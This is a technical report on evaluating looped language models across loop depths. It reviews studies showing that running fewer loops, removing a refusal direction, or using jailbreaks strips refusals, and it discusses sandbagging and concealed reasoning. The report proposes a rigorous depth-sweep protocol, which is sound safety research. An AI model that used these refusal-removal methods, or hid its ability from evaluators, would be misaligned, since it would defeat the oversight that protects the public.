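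An evaluator can narrow the gap by fine-tuning the model at the new depth on harmless material, and can then test it on hazardous tasks. Any rise in the hazardous score would not come from dangerous facts in the training data, though the data may have taught the model to reason better. Comparing the model with a second copy trained on the same data at the original depth would show how much of the rise came from the extra loops.

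Whether the distinction matters depends on the threat. An attacker who holds the weights cares whether they can afford to produce an ability, not where it came from. The evaluator should therefore allow as much training as the attacker could pay for, and compare the result with what the same attacker could do with an ordinary model. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary OLMo model scored 44% on GSM8K after the same 50 billion tokens, while the looped versions scored 56% to 57% at their mean depths. Looping therefore added about 12 points on that benchmark, but the looped versions cost more to train.

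If the model runs only on a company's servers and customers can't fine-tune it, large training budgets matter mainly for the company's own updates, each of which could move abilities from one depth to another. If the worry is sandbagging, a small budget is better for finding out what the model can already do. A sharp rise in performance after a few dozen examples suggests that the ability was already there, while a rise after billions of tokens could have come from the training itself.

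## Do refusals and other safety behaviour change with depth?

A model can fail a hazardous task because it can't do it or because it refuses to try. Both count as failures, so a capability test can mistake a refusal for inability. If A(r) is the share of requests that the model attempts at r loops, and C(r) is its success rate on those attempts, the measured score is

S(r) = A(r) × C(r)

Suppose a model at one loop attempts 70% of questions about a pathogen, refuses the rest, and gets 20% of its attempts right, so it scores 14%. At four loops it attempts 10% and gets 60% of those right, so it scores 6%. The score falls with depth even though accuracy on attempted questions triples. Refusals, unlike sandbagging, are usually visible in the transcript, so an evaluator can count them separately.

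### Ouro's results on harmful requests

Zhu and colleagues tested Ouro on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 prohibited categories. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5. The base models could write up to 128 tokens and always chose the most likely next token. The Thinking versions could write up to 8,192 tokens, with some random sampling.

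Zhu and colleagues tested both model sizes at one to eight loops and plotted the results. Harmful responses became rarer as the loop count rose, even past the four loops used in training. At four loops, the harmfulness rate was 0.9% for the smaller Thinking model and 0.3% for the larger one. An ordinary model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, also had a rate of 0.9%. The test used 330 requests, so the smaller Thinking model gave three harmful responses and the larger one gave one, which is too small a difference to show that the larger model is safer.

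To look for a cause, Zhu and colleagues recorded the smaller model's internal state for 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, all beginning with "How to". They plotted the states using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The two groups moved further apart as the loop count rose, and most unsafe responses came from questions near the boundary between them. The researchers suggest that the model answers unsafely when it fails to identify a question as harmful, and that extra loops help it identify harmful questions.

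Weaker ability can't explain the improvement from one loop to four, because Ouro's benchmark scores rise over that range. It could explain the improvement beyond four loops, where the scores fall again, because a garbled or useless answer lowers the harmfulness rate just as a refusal does.

The best control would be a copy of the model trained not to refuse. If its harmful output also fell between four and eight loops, declining ability would explain at least part of the drop. Matched harmless questions would also help, since a loss of ability should make those answers worse. Nobody appears to have published either control for Ouro beyond four loops.

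### Refusals at fewer loops

In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) gave Ouro 260 harmful and 200 harmless requests at one to four loops. Another model judged whether each answer was a refusal or gave real help. They discarded answers with heavy repetition so that broken text would not count as help. The table shows percentages for the smaller Thinking model.

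| Loops | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Helps with harmful requests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6 | 17.3 | 62.2 | 30.8 |
| 2 | 70.5 | 6.2 | 20.5 | 69.2 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 87.3 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 77.5 |

The model scores 89% as high on GSM8K with two loops as with four, but it helps with harmful requests about five times as often. Broken text explains little of this increase, because over 99% of the answers to harmful requests passed the filter for broken text. The one-loop figures are weaker evidence, because only 98 of the 260 answers passed the filter and the measured rate of harmful help fell from 62% to 47% when a larger model judged the answers.

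The larger Thinking model helped with 34% of harmful requests at one loop, 5% at two loops and 3.5% at four. Nearly all its answers at one loop were readable.

Azizi and colleagues also compared the probability of a sentence that begins to comply with that of a refusal, which required no written answers from the models. In the smaller Thinking model, the complying sentence was more likely than the refusal for 41% of harmful requests at four loops and 77% at one loop. For harmless requests, the figure barely changed. The larger Thinking model showed no such effect.

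The paper also claims that refusals disappear faster than mathematical ability, but the evidence for this is weaker. The measure is the refusal gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. At one loop, the smaller Thinking model kept 40% of its GSM8K score and 16% of its refusal gap. The other two models in this comparison showed smaller differences, which could be due to chance.

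These experiments also cast doubt on Zhu and colleagues' explanation. A simple classifier that read the model's state after one loop separated harmful from harmless requests almost as well as one that read the final state. Principal component analysis can miss this information because it shows only the directions of greatest variation.

Later loops seem to matter more for turning this information into a refusal. Azizi and colleagues computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average state for requests the model answered from the average for those it refused. The directions after one loop and after four differed greatly in the two smaller models but were much closer in the larger model, which kept more of its refusals. Removing the direction from the smaller non-Thinking model at four loops cut its refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 13% and raised harmful help from 5% to 85%.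 The model was already able to give this help, but a test of the released version would have missed most of that ability.

The released version of Huginn helps with many harmful requests even at 32 loops, so Azizi and colleagues first trained it to refuse at its final loop. The trained model showed the same pattern, giving harmful help in 3% of cases at 32 loops and 19% at 4.

Reducing computation doesn't always weaken refusals first. When Azizi and colleagues removed two of the 28 layers from Qwen3-1.7B, a model without recurrence, it kept 63% of its GSM8K score and 89% of its refusal gap. This isn't an equal comparison with Ouro, though, because Ouro was trained to make predictions after every loop, while Qwen was never trained to work without those layers.

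Ordinary models that have learned to skip layers are a closer match. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) found that a full Llama model gave unsafe responses to 8% of harmful requests, compared with 42% and 31% for two layer-skipping versions. Restoring skipped layers made the responses safer or less safe, depending on which layers were restored.

### Jailbreaks

The results change with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat refusals. In *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested both sizes of Ouro on plain harmful requests and on jailbreaks. They used three automated methods to build jailbreaks against each of the four depths, then ran every jailbreak at all four. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses.

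| Loops | 1.4B, plain | 1.4B, jailbreak | 2.6B, plain | 2.6B, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.9 | 29.9 | 41.1 | 48.1 |
| 2 | 39.3 | 48.9 | 21.7 | 70.2 |
| 3 | 26.9 | 61.8 | 29.6 | 72.9 |
| 4 | 24.4 | 61.1 | 28.3 | 71.5 |

On plain requests, safety shows no steady trend with depth, and the two model sizes are least safe at different depths. Jailbreaks succeed least often at one loop and most often at three. The rate at one loop may be low partly because a one-loop model follows complicated prompts too poorly to produce a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues do not describe any filter for broken text.

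Azizi and colleagues found the opposite trend with a simpler jailbreak that asks the model to speak as an immoral fictional character. The larger Thinking model gave harmful help in 83% of cases at one loop and 72% at four. The two studies used different versions of Ouro, different attacks and different judges, so it isn't clear which difference caused the disagreement.

Safety training can also change the depth at which a model is least safe. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model on safety examples, it gave harmful responses to 20% of plain requests at two loops and 69% at four. Before this training, the rate at four loops was 28%. Under jailbreaks, the fine-tuned model was least safe at three loops.

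Some of these responses may be less harmful than the label suggests. The safety examples teach the model to outline an answer before checking whether it is safe. In one published case from a later training stage, the model at four loops outlined how to steal hospital records and then refused, but the classifier still labelled the response harmful.

### The most capable depth and the least safe depth

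How much a model helps with harmful tasks depends on how often it complies and how good its answers are. As a rough illustration, the next table multiplies the rate at which the smaller Thinking model gave harmful help in Azizi and colleagues' test by its scores on two mathematics benchmarks. The calculation assumes that hazardous tasks are as hard as the benchmark questions, and that the model is equally competent on the requests it accepts and those it refuses.

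| Loops | Harmful help × GSM8K score | Harmful help × OlympiadBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 1% |
| 2 | 14% | 12% |
| 3 | 4% | 4% |
| 4 | 3% | 3% |

The most dangerous setting would be one loop on easy tasks and two loops on harder ones, because the one-loop model complies often but can do little on harder tasks. The model is most capable at three or four loops, so an evaluator who tests only those depths could miss the one at which the released model gives the most dangerous help. If someone removed the refusals, three or four loops would become the most dangerous setting.

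Early exit needs its own tests. When Azizi and colleagues set Ouro's exit gate to stop as early as possible in their experiment, the smaller Thinking model averaged 2.44 loops on harmful requests and 2.40 on harmless ones, so harmful requests did not get noticeably more computation.

Results at fixed depths may not predict how a model behaves with the gate either. In the smaller non-Thinking model, the gate used 1.85 loops on average and the refusal gap was 70 percentage points, while interpolating between the fixed-depth results would have predicted 47. In the two Thinking models, the prediction was within 5 points of the actual gap.

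### Comparison with longer written reasoning

Researchers have also studied safety when models get more computation by writing more reasoning tokens. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open reasoning models budgets of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. They cut off the reasoning at the limit and prompted the model to continue if it stopped early.

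| Test | Effect of more reasoning on the final answer | Effect when the reasoning text also counts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document) | Safer: QwQ-32B resisted about 35% of attacks at first and 75% at the end | Less safe: R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% to below 20% |
| Prompt extraction (attempts to reveal a secret) | Safer: QwQ-32B rose from about 60% to 80% | Less safe: R1-Qwen-14B fell by roughly 60% |
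| Harmful requests | Little change: Qwen3-8B stayed near 70% | Less safe: models fell by 20–40% |

The text becomes less safe partly because a longer text has more places for something harmful to appear. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it, then the probability that a text of L tokens does so at least once is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

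With p = 0.0001, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Extra loops add no text, so they don't directly increase this kind of exposure. The hidden computation could still lead to a harmful action, for example if the model can use tools.

Refusals of harmful requests changed much more with the number of loops than with the length of written reasoning. One likely reason is that a low loop count reduces the computation that produces the refusal, while a small token budget leaves the computation behind each token intact. Longer reasoning probably helped against prompt injection by giving the model more room to apply the prompt's rule to ignore other instructions. Extra loops might help in the same way, but neither study of Ouro's refusals tested prompt injection or extraction. A looped reasoning model can use both extra loops and longer reasoning, so a safety test should vary them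 together.

### Which version of the model to test

Capability tests should use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because refusals hide some of the model's ability, and how much they hide changes with depth. Removing the refusal direction doesn't reliably produce such a version. It worked well on the smaller non-Thinking Ouro model, but afterwards the smaller Thinking model still refused 75% of harmful requests and the larger Thinking model refused 89%. Fine-tuning the model to comply may work better. With either method, the evaluator should measure the remaining refusals at every depth and check that the model's scores on harmless tasks haven't dropped.

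Safeguard tests should run the released version at every depth the product can use, with the prompts, filters and exit settings users will encounter. They should include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look safe. Azizi and colleagues safety-trained the smaller non-Thinking model on its final loop only. When run for one loop, it gave harmful help in under 1% of cases but refused 87% of harmless requests. When they trained it at randomly chosen loops instead, harmful help was just as rare and refusals of harmless requests fell to 59%.

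Safety training at several depths doesn't remove the need to test each one. Wang and colleagues averaged a standard preference-training loss over all four depths, and the model resisted jailbreaks no better than after ordinary training at four loops.

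## How should a dangerous-capability evaluation sweep depth?

No published standard appears to exist for testing dangerous capabilities across loop counts. Azizi and colleagues observe that safety evaluations give one number per model, measured at full depth. Their experiments come closest to a depth-by-depth safety protocol, but they measure refusals rather than dangerous capabilities. Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, propose a "Depth Control Protocol" for working out why a looped model gets worse with fewer loops. It is a research tool and doesn't involve hazardous tasks.

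An evaluator therefore has to assemble a procedure from experiments on small looped models and from research on token budgets, which is much more developed. Nobody appears to have tried the whole procedure on hazardous tasks.

### A precedent from token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied what happens when a model may use many more tokens than usual. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) brings together results for 12 models on seven benchmarks. The researchers ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks and reused earlier AISI results for the two cybersecurity benchmarks. They did not vary any model's loop count.

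The token caps covered everything the model read and wrote, and ranged from 5 million to 100 million per run. In the main experiment, when the text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary the model had written, which is called compaction. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, it learned whether each answer was right. Each task had five runs under each condition.

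| Benchmark | Token cap per run | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 71 capture-the-flag tasks (hacking exercises) | 50 million | 10 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (simulated attack on a company network) | 100 million | 3 of 5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 10 million | 6 of 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | Some |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 10 million | Some |
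| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 5 million | Some |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 10 million | 0 of 6 |

The cybersecurity results matter most for hazard testing. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to find a hidden string, for example by breaking into a practice website. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of these tasks were solved only when models had budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. For the best recent models, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million lifted the estimated time horizon at 80% success on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14.

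McFadyen and colleagues advise evaluators to report capability as a function of compute, because a single score can't show whether the model would have done better with more compute. They also ask evaluators to state the test's rules in full and to compare models at matched budgets over a wide range.

This advice carries over to loop count, except that the evaluator has to run each depth separately. In the AISI study, a task counts as solved once the model first submits a correct answer, so the success rate can't fall as the budget grows, and one long run shows what the model would have achieved under every smaller cap. Loop count is different because extra loops can make a model worse and each loop count produces different text.

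### Settings to record and hold fixed

A depth sweep changes only the loop count. Looped models have several settings that ordinary models lack, and most of them can change the score.

| Setting | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Loop count | The software ignores the requested number, or runs extra loops and discards them |
| Exit rule and threshold | Tokens stop early although the evaluator asked for many loops |
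| Per-token routing | A learned component assigns each token its own depth, so no single r describes the run |
| Cache sharing | Loops read records of past tokens that a different loop stored |
| State carried between tokens | Hidden computation continues from one token to the next |
| Random starting state | Two runs with the same prompt and settings give different answers |
| Decoding (how the program picks tokens) | A rule that suits the trained depth works badly at others |
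| Token limit | Some depths fail only because they run out of room |

The record also has to cover ordinary details such as the exact version of the model's weights, the numerical precision, the version of the testing software and the token limit. *Depth-recurrent LM probe artifacts* lists these for Ouro and warns that two result files are comparable only if they match. Its runs also had prefix caching turned off, which saves time by reusing work on prompts that begin the same way. If the software reused work from a four-loop run in an eight-loop run, the score would mix the two depths.

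Decoding needs particular care because a model can be badly calibrated at depths it rarely saw in training. A program usually divides the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities, and a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Dau and colleagues refitted the temperature at every depth of a looped model that was trained at only one depth. Applying its repeated layers eight times instead of once had seemed to improve its predictions by 1.43 nats, but they attributed about a quarter of that gap to poor calibration when the layers were applied once. Refitting made almost no difference for Huginn, which was trained at many depths.

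An evaluator who uses the same sampling temperature at every depth could therefore mistake a calibration problem for missing ability. Always taking the top-ranked token avoids this, because temperature doesn't change the ranking, but it also removes the variety that makes repeated attempts useful. Trying two or three temperatures at each depth on harmless tasks is a reasonable compromise.

Better decoding can also make up for fewer loops. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) tested a method called LoopCD on four families of looped models, including Ouro and Huginn. With half the loops, it matched or beat ordinary decoding at full depth. A sweep that uses only ordinary decoding may therefore underestimate a model's capabilities at every depth, including shallow ones.

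### Forced depth and adaptive depth

Ouro's exit gate stops the model once the cumulative probability of stopping reaches a threshold q. Suppose the gate puts the chance of stopping at 0.1 after the first loop, 0.3 after the second and 0.6 after the third. The cumulative probabilities are then

after loop 1: 0.10

after loop 2: 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37

after loop 3: 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.75

after loop 4: 1 (the last permitted loop)

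With q = 0.3 the model stops after two loops, with q = 0.5 after three, and with q = 0.9 after four. With q = 1, every token gets all four loops. The rule is deterministic, so the same state and threshold always give the same depth.

Shapiro separates whether such a model can do useful work at a given depth from whether its exit rule picks the right depth. Evaluators can test the first by forcing every token through the same number of loops, and the second by running the model with its exit rule switched on, which also shows what users of the product will get.

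Forced runs can't replace adaptive ones, because runs with the same average depth can score differently. Zhu and colleagues tested two versions of Ouro's gate, which differed only in how they were trained, on MMLU at an average of 2.5 loops. One scored about 64% and the other 66%. A third rule, which stops when the internal state moves less than a set distance between loops, came within one or two points of the better gate.

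Adaptive runs, in which a gate sets the depth, can't replace runs at forced depths. A gate trained to save computation may stop before the model finishes a hard problem, and anyone who holds the weights can turn it off. An evaluator should therefore force each depth in the sweep, then run the adaptive mode at the product's own threshold and at a few others that an operator could choose. For models with per-token routing, the evaluator should likewise do one run with the router on and, where the design allows, others with it overridden.

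The software should log how many loops each token received in every adaptive run. Common inference programs assume that every token follows the same path through the model. Zhu and colleagues found that this assumption broke their attempts at reinforcement learning with early exit, so evaluators should verify the setting in the configuration file.

### Cache settings can fake inability

Memory-saving settings can make a capable model look incapable. Zhu and colleagues ran Ouro's smaller base model at four loops and tried keeping a single record of past tokens as it wrote its answers, instead of one record per loop.

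| Record kept | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All four loops | 78.92 | 82.40 |
| Last loop only | 78.85 | 80.40 |
| Average of the four | 78.73 | 78.52 |
| First loop only | 18.73 | 8.43 |

The first-loop setting is the most likely to mislead an evaluator, because its failure looks like an ordinary result. *Depth-recurrent LM probe artifacts* reports that the same model scored 20% on GSM8K with only one loop. Someone who tested one loop and then four with the faulty cache would get 20% and 19%, and might conclude that looping adds nothing.

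The safe choices also depend on the stage of the computation. Sharing records while the model read the prompt lowered its GSM8K score by more than 10 points. All of these results come from runs with four loops, so a setting that works at four may fail at 16.

Before a sweep, the evaluator should reproduce the developer's published score at the trained depth, with a full cache. They should then repeat a small part of the test at the greatest depth, with and without any memory-saving option. If the full cache doesn't fit in memory at that depth, using shorter prompts or fewer simultaneous runs is safer than using an untested memory-saving option.

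### Choosing the loop counts

Doubling the loop count at each step covers a wide range with few runs. For Huginn, whose training averaged about 32 loops, the steps could be 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. The highest loop count should reach the model's available depth, which has to be determined separately. For a model with a narrow range, such as Dory, it takes little work to test every trained loop count from one to four and then continue to 8 and beyond.

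If a model can solve a task over a range of loop counts whose top is at least twice its bottom, doubling the count at each step also guarantees at least one test inside that range. Doubling can miss narrower ranges. For example, a model that solves a task only between 9 and 15 loops would fail it at both 8 and 16.

The evaluator should therefore also test loop counts on either side of the one that scored best. For example, if Ouro's larger Thinking model were tested only at 1, 2, 4 and 8 loops, its best AIME 2024 score would be 64.7%, at four loops. Adding tests at 3 and 6 loops would reveal a score of 70.3% at three. If Huginn scored best at 32 loops, the evaluator would add 24 and 48.

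Evaluators should choose the depths to add in this second round separately for each kind of task, because a laboratory-knowledge test and a hacking test could need different ones. They should not refine around each individual task's peak, because with five runs per task most of the apparent peaks would be noise.

### Crossing depth with the token budget

A token limit affects some depths more than others. On agentic tasks, Dory generates up to 2.5 times as many tokens at one loop as at four, so a tight limit would cut off the shallow runs first. At 20 loops, Ouro's output degenerates into endless repetition, so a larger limit there would only use more compute.

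Evaluators therefore need to test depth and token limit together. Comparing depths at a fixed token limit isolates the effect of depth, while comparing them at fixed total computation shows which setting an attacker with limited compute would prefer. For Huginn, the computation that generates 500 tokens at 32 loops could generate 3,300 tokens at 4 loops, but only 128 tokens at 128 loops. Many tasks have no solution that fits in 128 tokens, so the deepest setting could score worse at fixed computation even if it gets each token right more often.

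An evaluator can test every combination of depth and token limit without a separate run for each. They can run each depth once with the largest token limit, record how many tokens the model has used when it first solves each task, and read off the results for all smaller limits, as McFadyen and colleagues did. This works only if the model gets no information about its limit, since a model told it has few tokens left may behave differently.

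Azizi and colleagues used two further checks to separate length from ability. For models that used their whole token budget thinking, they ended the thinking early and forced an answer. They also cut every answer to the shortest length that the same prompt had produced at any depth. Cutting answers suits tests of refusals, which usually show in the opening words, but it would ruin a long piece of code. Forcing an answer suits hazard tests better, because it shows whether a model that ran out of tokens had already found the solution.

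They also set limits on repetition to identify broken text. An answer passed if no more than 25% of its three-word sequences had appeared earlier in the same answer and no more than 2% of its neighboring word pairs were the same word twice. A capability test should count broken answers as failures but also report how common they are, because a depth where 90% of answers break down needs different follow-up from one where the model writes clear but wrong answers.

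### When to stop adding loops

McFadyen and colleagues measured whether a curve was still rising by comparing the score at the cap with the score at half the cap. The same measure works for loops:

g(r) = (S(r) − S(r/2)) / log₁₀ 2

g(r) is the number of points a model's score gains per tenfold increase in r, the number of loops. Growth below 1 point was classed as weak. By this standard, Huginn had levelled off at 32 loops on SciQ (g = −0.3) but not on MMLU (g = 7.3).

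Applying the rule at shallow depths would be a mistake, because an evaluator who stopped at the first flat stretch of Huginn's MMLU curve would have missed the entire gain. The threshold is also too fine for small tests. One point per tenfold increase is about 0.3 points per doubling, and the error in a test of 40 tasks is many times larger than that.

A workable rule, fixed before anyone sees the results, might be:

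1. Run every doubling up to four times the typical trained depth, whatever the scores do.
2. Beyond that, keep doubling until the available depth, unless two doublings in a row bring no newly solved task, and even the optimistic end of the error range shows a gain of less than 5 points.
3. If the sweep stops early, run a few of the hardest tasks at the available depth anyway.

The numbers 4 and 5 are judgment calls, and no experiment has established them. An evaluator who stops early should not make claims about depths they didn't test.

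### Picking the best depth on a small test

Hazard tests are often small because experts have to write and check every task. Suppose a test has 40 tasks and the model attempts each five times. The 200 runs carry less information than 200 separate tasks would, because some tasks are simply easier than others. If the correlation between two runs of the same task is 0.5, they are worth about

200 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 67

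independent runs. A score of 20% then has a standard error of about 5 points.

This error biases the result upward when the evaluator reports the highest score from several depths. If the true success rate were 20% at all six depths and the errors were independent, the highest of the six scores would average about 26%. Real errors are partly shared because the model attempts the same tasks at every depth, so the bias would usually be smaller.

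The standard remedy is to choose the depth on one set of tasks and measure the score on another. With only 40 tasks, the evaluator can choose on 20 and measure on the other 20, then swap the halves and average the two scores. The evaluator can also choose the depth on harmless tasks, which saves the hazardous ones for measurement, but the harmless tasks have to resemble the real test. Choosing Huginn's depth on science facts would have given a bad setting for MMLU. In a safety test, missing an ability is usually worse than overstating one, so the report should give the highest score at any depth alongside the held-out score.

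Evaluators can calculate error ranges with AISI's method, which draws a random set of tasks from the test, allowing repeats, then draws random runs within each task and recalculates the result. After 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the results gives the error range. In a depth sweep, each repetition should use the same drawn tasks at every depth, so that differences in task difficulty aren't mistaken for an effect of depth. The method fails when the model solves no tasks, because every repetition gives zero. In that case, the evaluator should report an exact upper limit on the success rate.

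McFadyen and colleagues also guard against lucky successes by counting a task as "unlocked" only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs. A model with a 5% chance of success per run will solve the task at least once in five runs 23% of the time, but at least twice only 2% of the time. If six depths are tested, the chance of at least two successes at one or more of them rises to about 13%, so when a task appears newly solved at just one depth, evaluators should run it more times at that depth before reporting it.

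### Depth or just more attempts?

A depth sweep gives the model extra attempts at each task as well as extra depths, and a model solves more tasks with extra attempts even when its depth stays the same. In the AISI study, splitting the same token budget into ten separate attempts raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro.

The chance of solving a task at least once across several depths is

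1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

where each p is the chance of success in one run at one of the k depths. If a model solves a task 10% of the time at all six depths, one run at each gives a 47% chance of at least one success. Six runs at a single depth also give 47%, so the sweep adds nothing. If the task is solvable only at 64 loops, six runs at 32 loops will all fail, and the sweep has found something real.

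The evaluator therefore needs a comparison that makes the same number of attempts at one depth, normally the depth that performed best on the separate tasks. A second comparison should match the sweep's total computation, because deeper runs use more of it. If the sweep solves more tasks than both comparisons, the variation in depth is probably responsible. Attempts at the single depth also need to vary enough. If the model always picks the top-ranked token and nothing else is random, repeated runs at that depth will all give the same answer.

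### What a sweep costs

Huginn uses about 3 × (1 + r) billion operations per token at r loops, excluding attention, according to the operation count from *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*. For the same number of tokens, a run at r loops therefore takes (1 + r) / 33 times as much compute as a run at 32 loops.

| Loops | Operations per token | Cost relative to 32 loops |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 billion | 0.15 |
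| 8 | 27 billion | 0.27 |
| 16 | 51 billion | 0.52 |
| 32 | 99 billion | 1.00 |
| 64 | 195 billion | 1.97 |
| 128 | 387 billion | 3.91 |
| All six | 774 billion | 7.8 |

The deepest setting accounts for half of the total compute, and adding a 256-loop setting would double the total again. Testing additional shallow depths takes little compute by comparison.

According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a hacking run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, running each of 71 tasks five times would cost roughly $3,600, and a sweep 7.8 times as expensive would cost roughly $28,000. These estimates assume that a looped model at its trained depth costs as much to run as the models AISI tested, and that the price rises in proportion to the number of operations.

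A cheap first round can cut the bill roughly in half. Suppose the evaluator does a fifth of the runs at all six depths, then completes the rest only at the two best, which turn out to be 32 and 64 loops. The cost is

0.2 × 7.8 + 0.8 × (1.00 + 1.97) ≈ 3.9

The main risk is dropping a depth that matters, and the size of that risk depends on which runs the evaluator leaves out. If 4 of the 40 tasks are solvable only at 128 loops, and the model solves each of them half the time, trying all 40 tasks once would miss this ability 6% of the time. Trying 8 random tasks five times each takes the same number of runs but would miss it about 41% of the time. Cutting runs per task is therefore better than cutting tasks.

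Screening with multiple-choice questions takes even less compute. One pass can give an answer for every depth, because a model running to 128 loops passes through the states for 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 on the way. Shapiro recorded predictions this way after each of the 14 loops. This doesn't save compute when the model has to write, because each depth would produce its own text. Multiple-choice scores can also be a poor guide to written reasoning, as Ouro's results past four loops suggest.

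Lowering the token limit for the first round carries a similar risk, because it would miss hacking tasks that models solve only after 10 million tokens and favor depths at which the model finishes quickly. AISI is working on predicting results at large token budgets from runs with smaller ones, but still lists this as an open question. Until such predictions work for depth as well, the full test should always include the trained depth and the greatest available depth, even if the first round finds nothing there.

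### Reporting the results

Published evaluations often leave out the limits that shaped their scores. McFadyen and colleagues found that, of 61 sources for the seven benchmarks, 69% gave no token limit and 77% gave no time limit. A report on a looped model should include these limits and also the trained and deployed depths, the loop counts tested, the exit, routing and cache settings, the decoding method, and any fine-tuning at the tested depths. It should give results for each task as well as averages, so that readers can check whether a deeper setting solves tasks that shallower settings do not.

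Cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, is also worth including because it shows which depth an attacker on a budget would choose. AISI credits this measure to Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability.

The results in the table below are invented. They are for a hypothetical model with Huginn's proportions, trained at about 32 loops and fine-tuned not to refuse. The test has 40 hacking tasks, a limit of 10 million tokens and a full cache. Every row except the last two uses five runs per task. Compute is relative to one run at 32 loops.

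The highest score is at 48 loops, but its error range overlaps widely with the one at 32 loops. The last two rows are better evidence that depth matters. Spreading 35 runs per task over seven depths solved 18 tasks at least twice, while 35 runs per task at 32 loops solved 13 at least twice. The sweep used about a third more computation, so a real report would add a comparison at equal computation. An attacker who wanted to solve any one task with the least computation would choose 8 loops.

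| Setting (all figures invented) | Finished answers (%) | Success rate (%), with 95% range | Tasks solved at least twice | Of these, new compared with five runs at 32 loops | Cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 loops | 97 | 3 (0–8) | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 5.1 |
| 8 loops | 98 | 9 (3–17) | 4 | 0 | 0.27 | 3.0 |
| 16 loops | 98 | 15 (7–24) | 7 | 1 | 0.52 | 3.4 |
| 32 loops | 99 | 20 (11–30) | 10 | – | 1.00 | 5.0 |
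| 48 loops | 97 | 24 (14–34) | 12 | 3 | 1.48 | 6.2 |
| 64 loops | 93 | 22 (12–32) | 11 | 4 | 1.97 | 9.0 |
| 128 loops | 41 | 6 (1–12) | 3 | 1 | 3.91 | 65 |
| Adaptive, q = 0.9 (average 24 loops) | 98 | 18 (9–27) | 9 | 0 | 0.76 | 4.2 |
| All seven fixed depths, 35 runs per task | 89 | 14 (8–21) | 18 | 8 | 1.33 | 9.4 |
| 32 loops, 35 runs per task | 99 | 20 (12–29) | 13 | 3 | 1.00 | 5.0 |

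## What is publicly known about GPT-6 Astra's recurrence and its safety tests?

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It is the first model the company rates as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. If Astra loops, testing it at the wrong depth could have far worse consequences than the same mistake with Huginn or Ouro. OpenAI has published detailed safety results for Astra, but they don't include a loop count.

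### The report and OpenAI's reply

On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post from the next day, the article compared OpenAI's approach to Huginn's. The article also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the model's written reasoning legible.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X a few hours later that the "depth of the computation graph" in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". His colleagues Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Micah Carroll made similar statements. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …* that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers accused The Information of causing undue alarm. They said the company had limited its use of looping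 so that the reasoning stays legible, and Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later.

Pachocki's quoted words neither confirm nor deny that Astra loops. Kahn's paraphrase comes closer to a confirmation, but it is still a journalist's summary.

Some of the alarm came from a misunderstanding of looping. A looped reasoning model still writes a chain of thought, as Raschka points out, so Kahn is wrong to say of looped models in general that the final answer is the only readable output. OpenAI and several outside testers have read Astra's chain of thought.

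Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and a third safety employee, Jasmine Wang. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, the three had raised concerns that OpenAI might be giving its models a new capacity to conceal their thinking. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this account. Understanding AI also reports that a recent architecture change lets OpenAI's models compute for longer before each token of reasoning, which fits the earlier reports of looping.

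### How many loops Pachocki's statement allows

*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* offers a guess of three to four loops. It assumes that a single pass through Astra is somewhat shallower than GPT-4, but at least half as deep. If the whole stack repeats and the total depth is at most twice GPT-4's, then

r ≤ 2 × (GPT-4's depth) / (depth of one pass)

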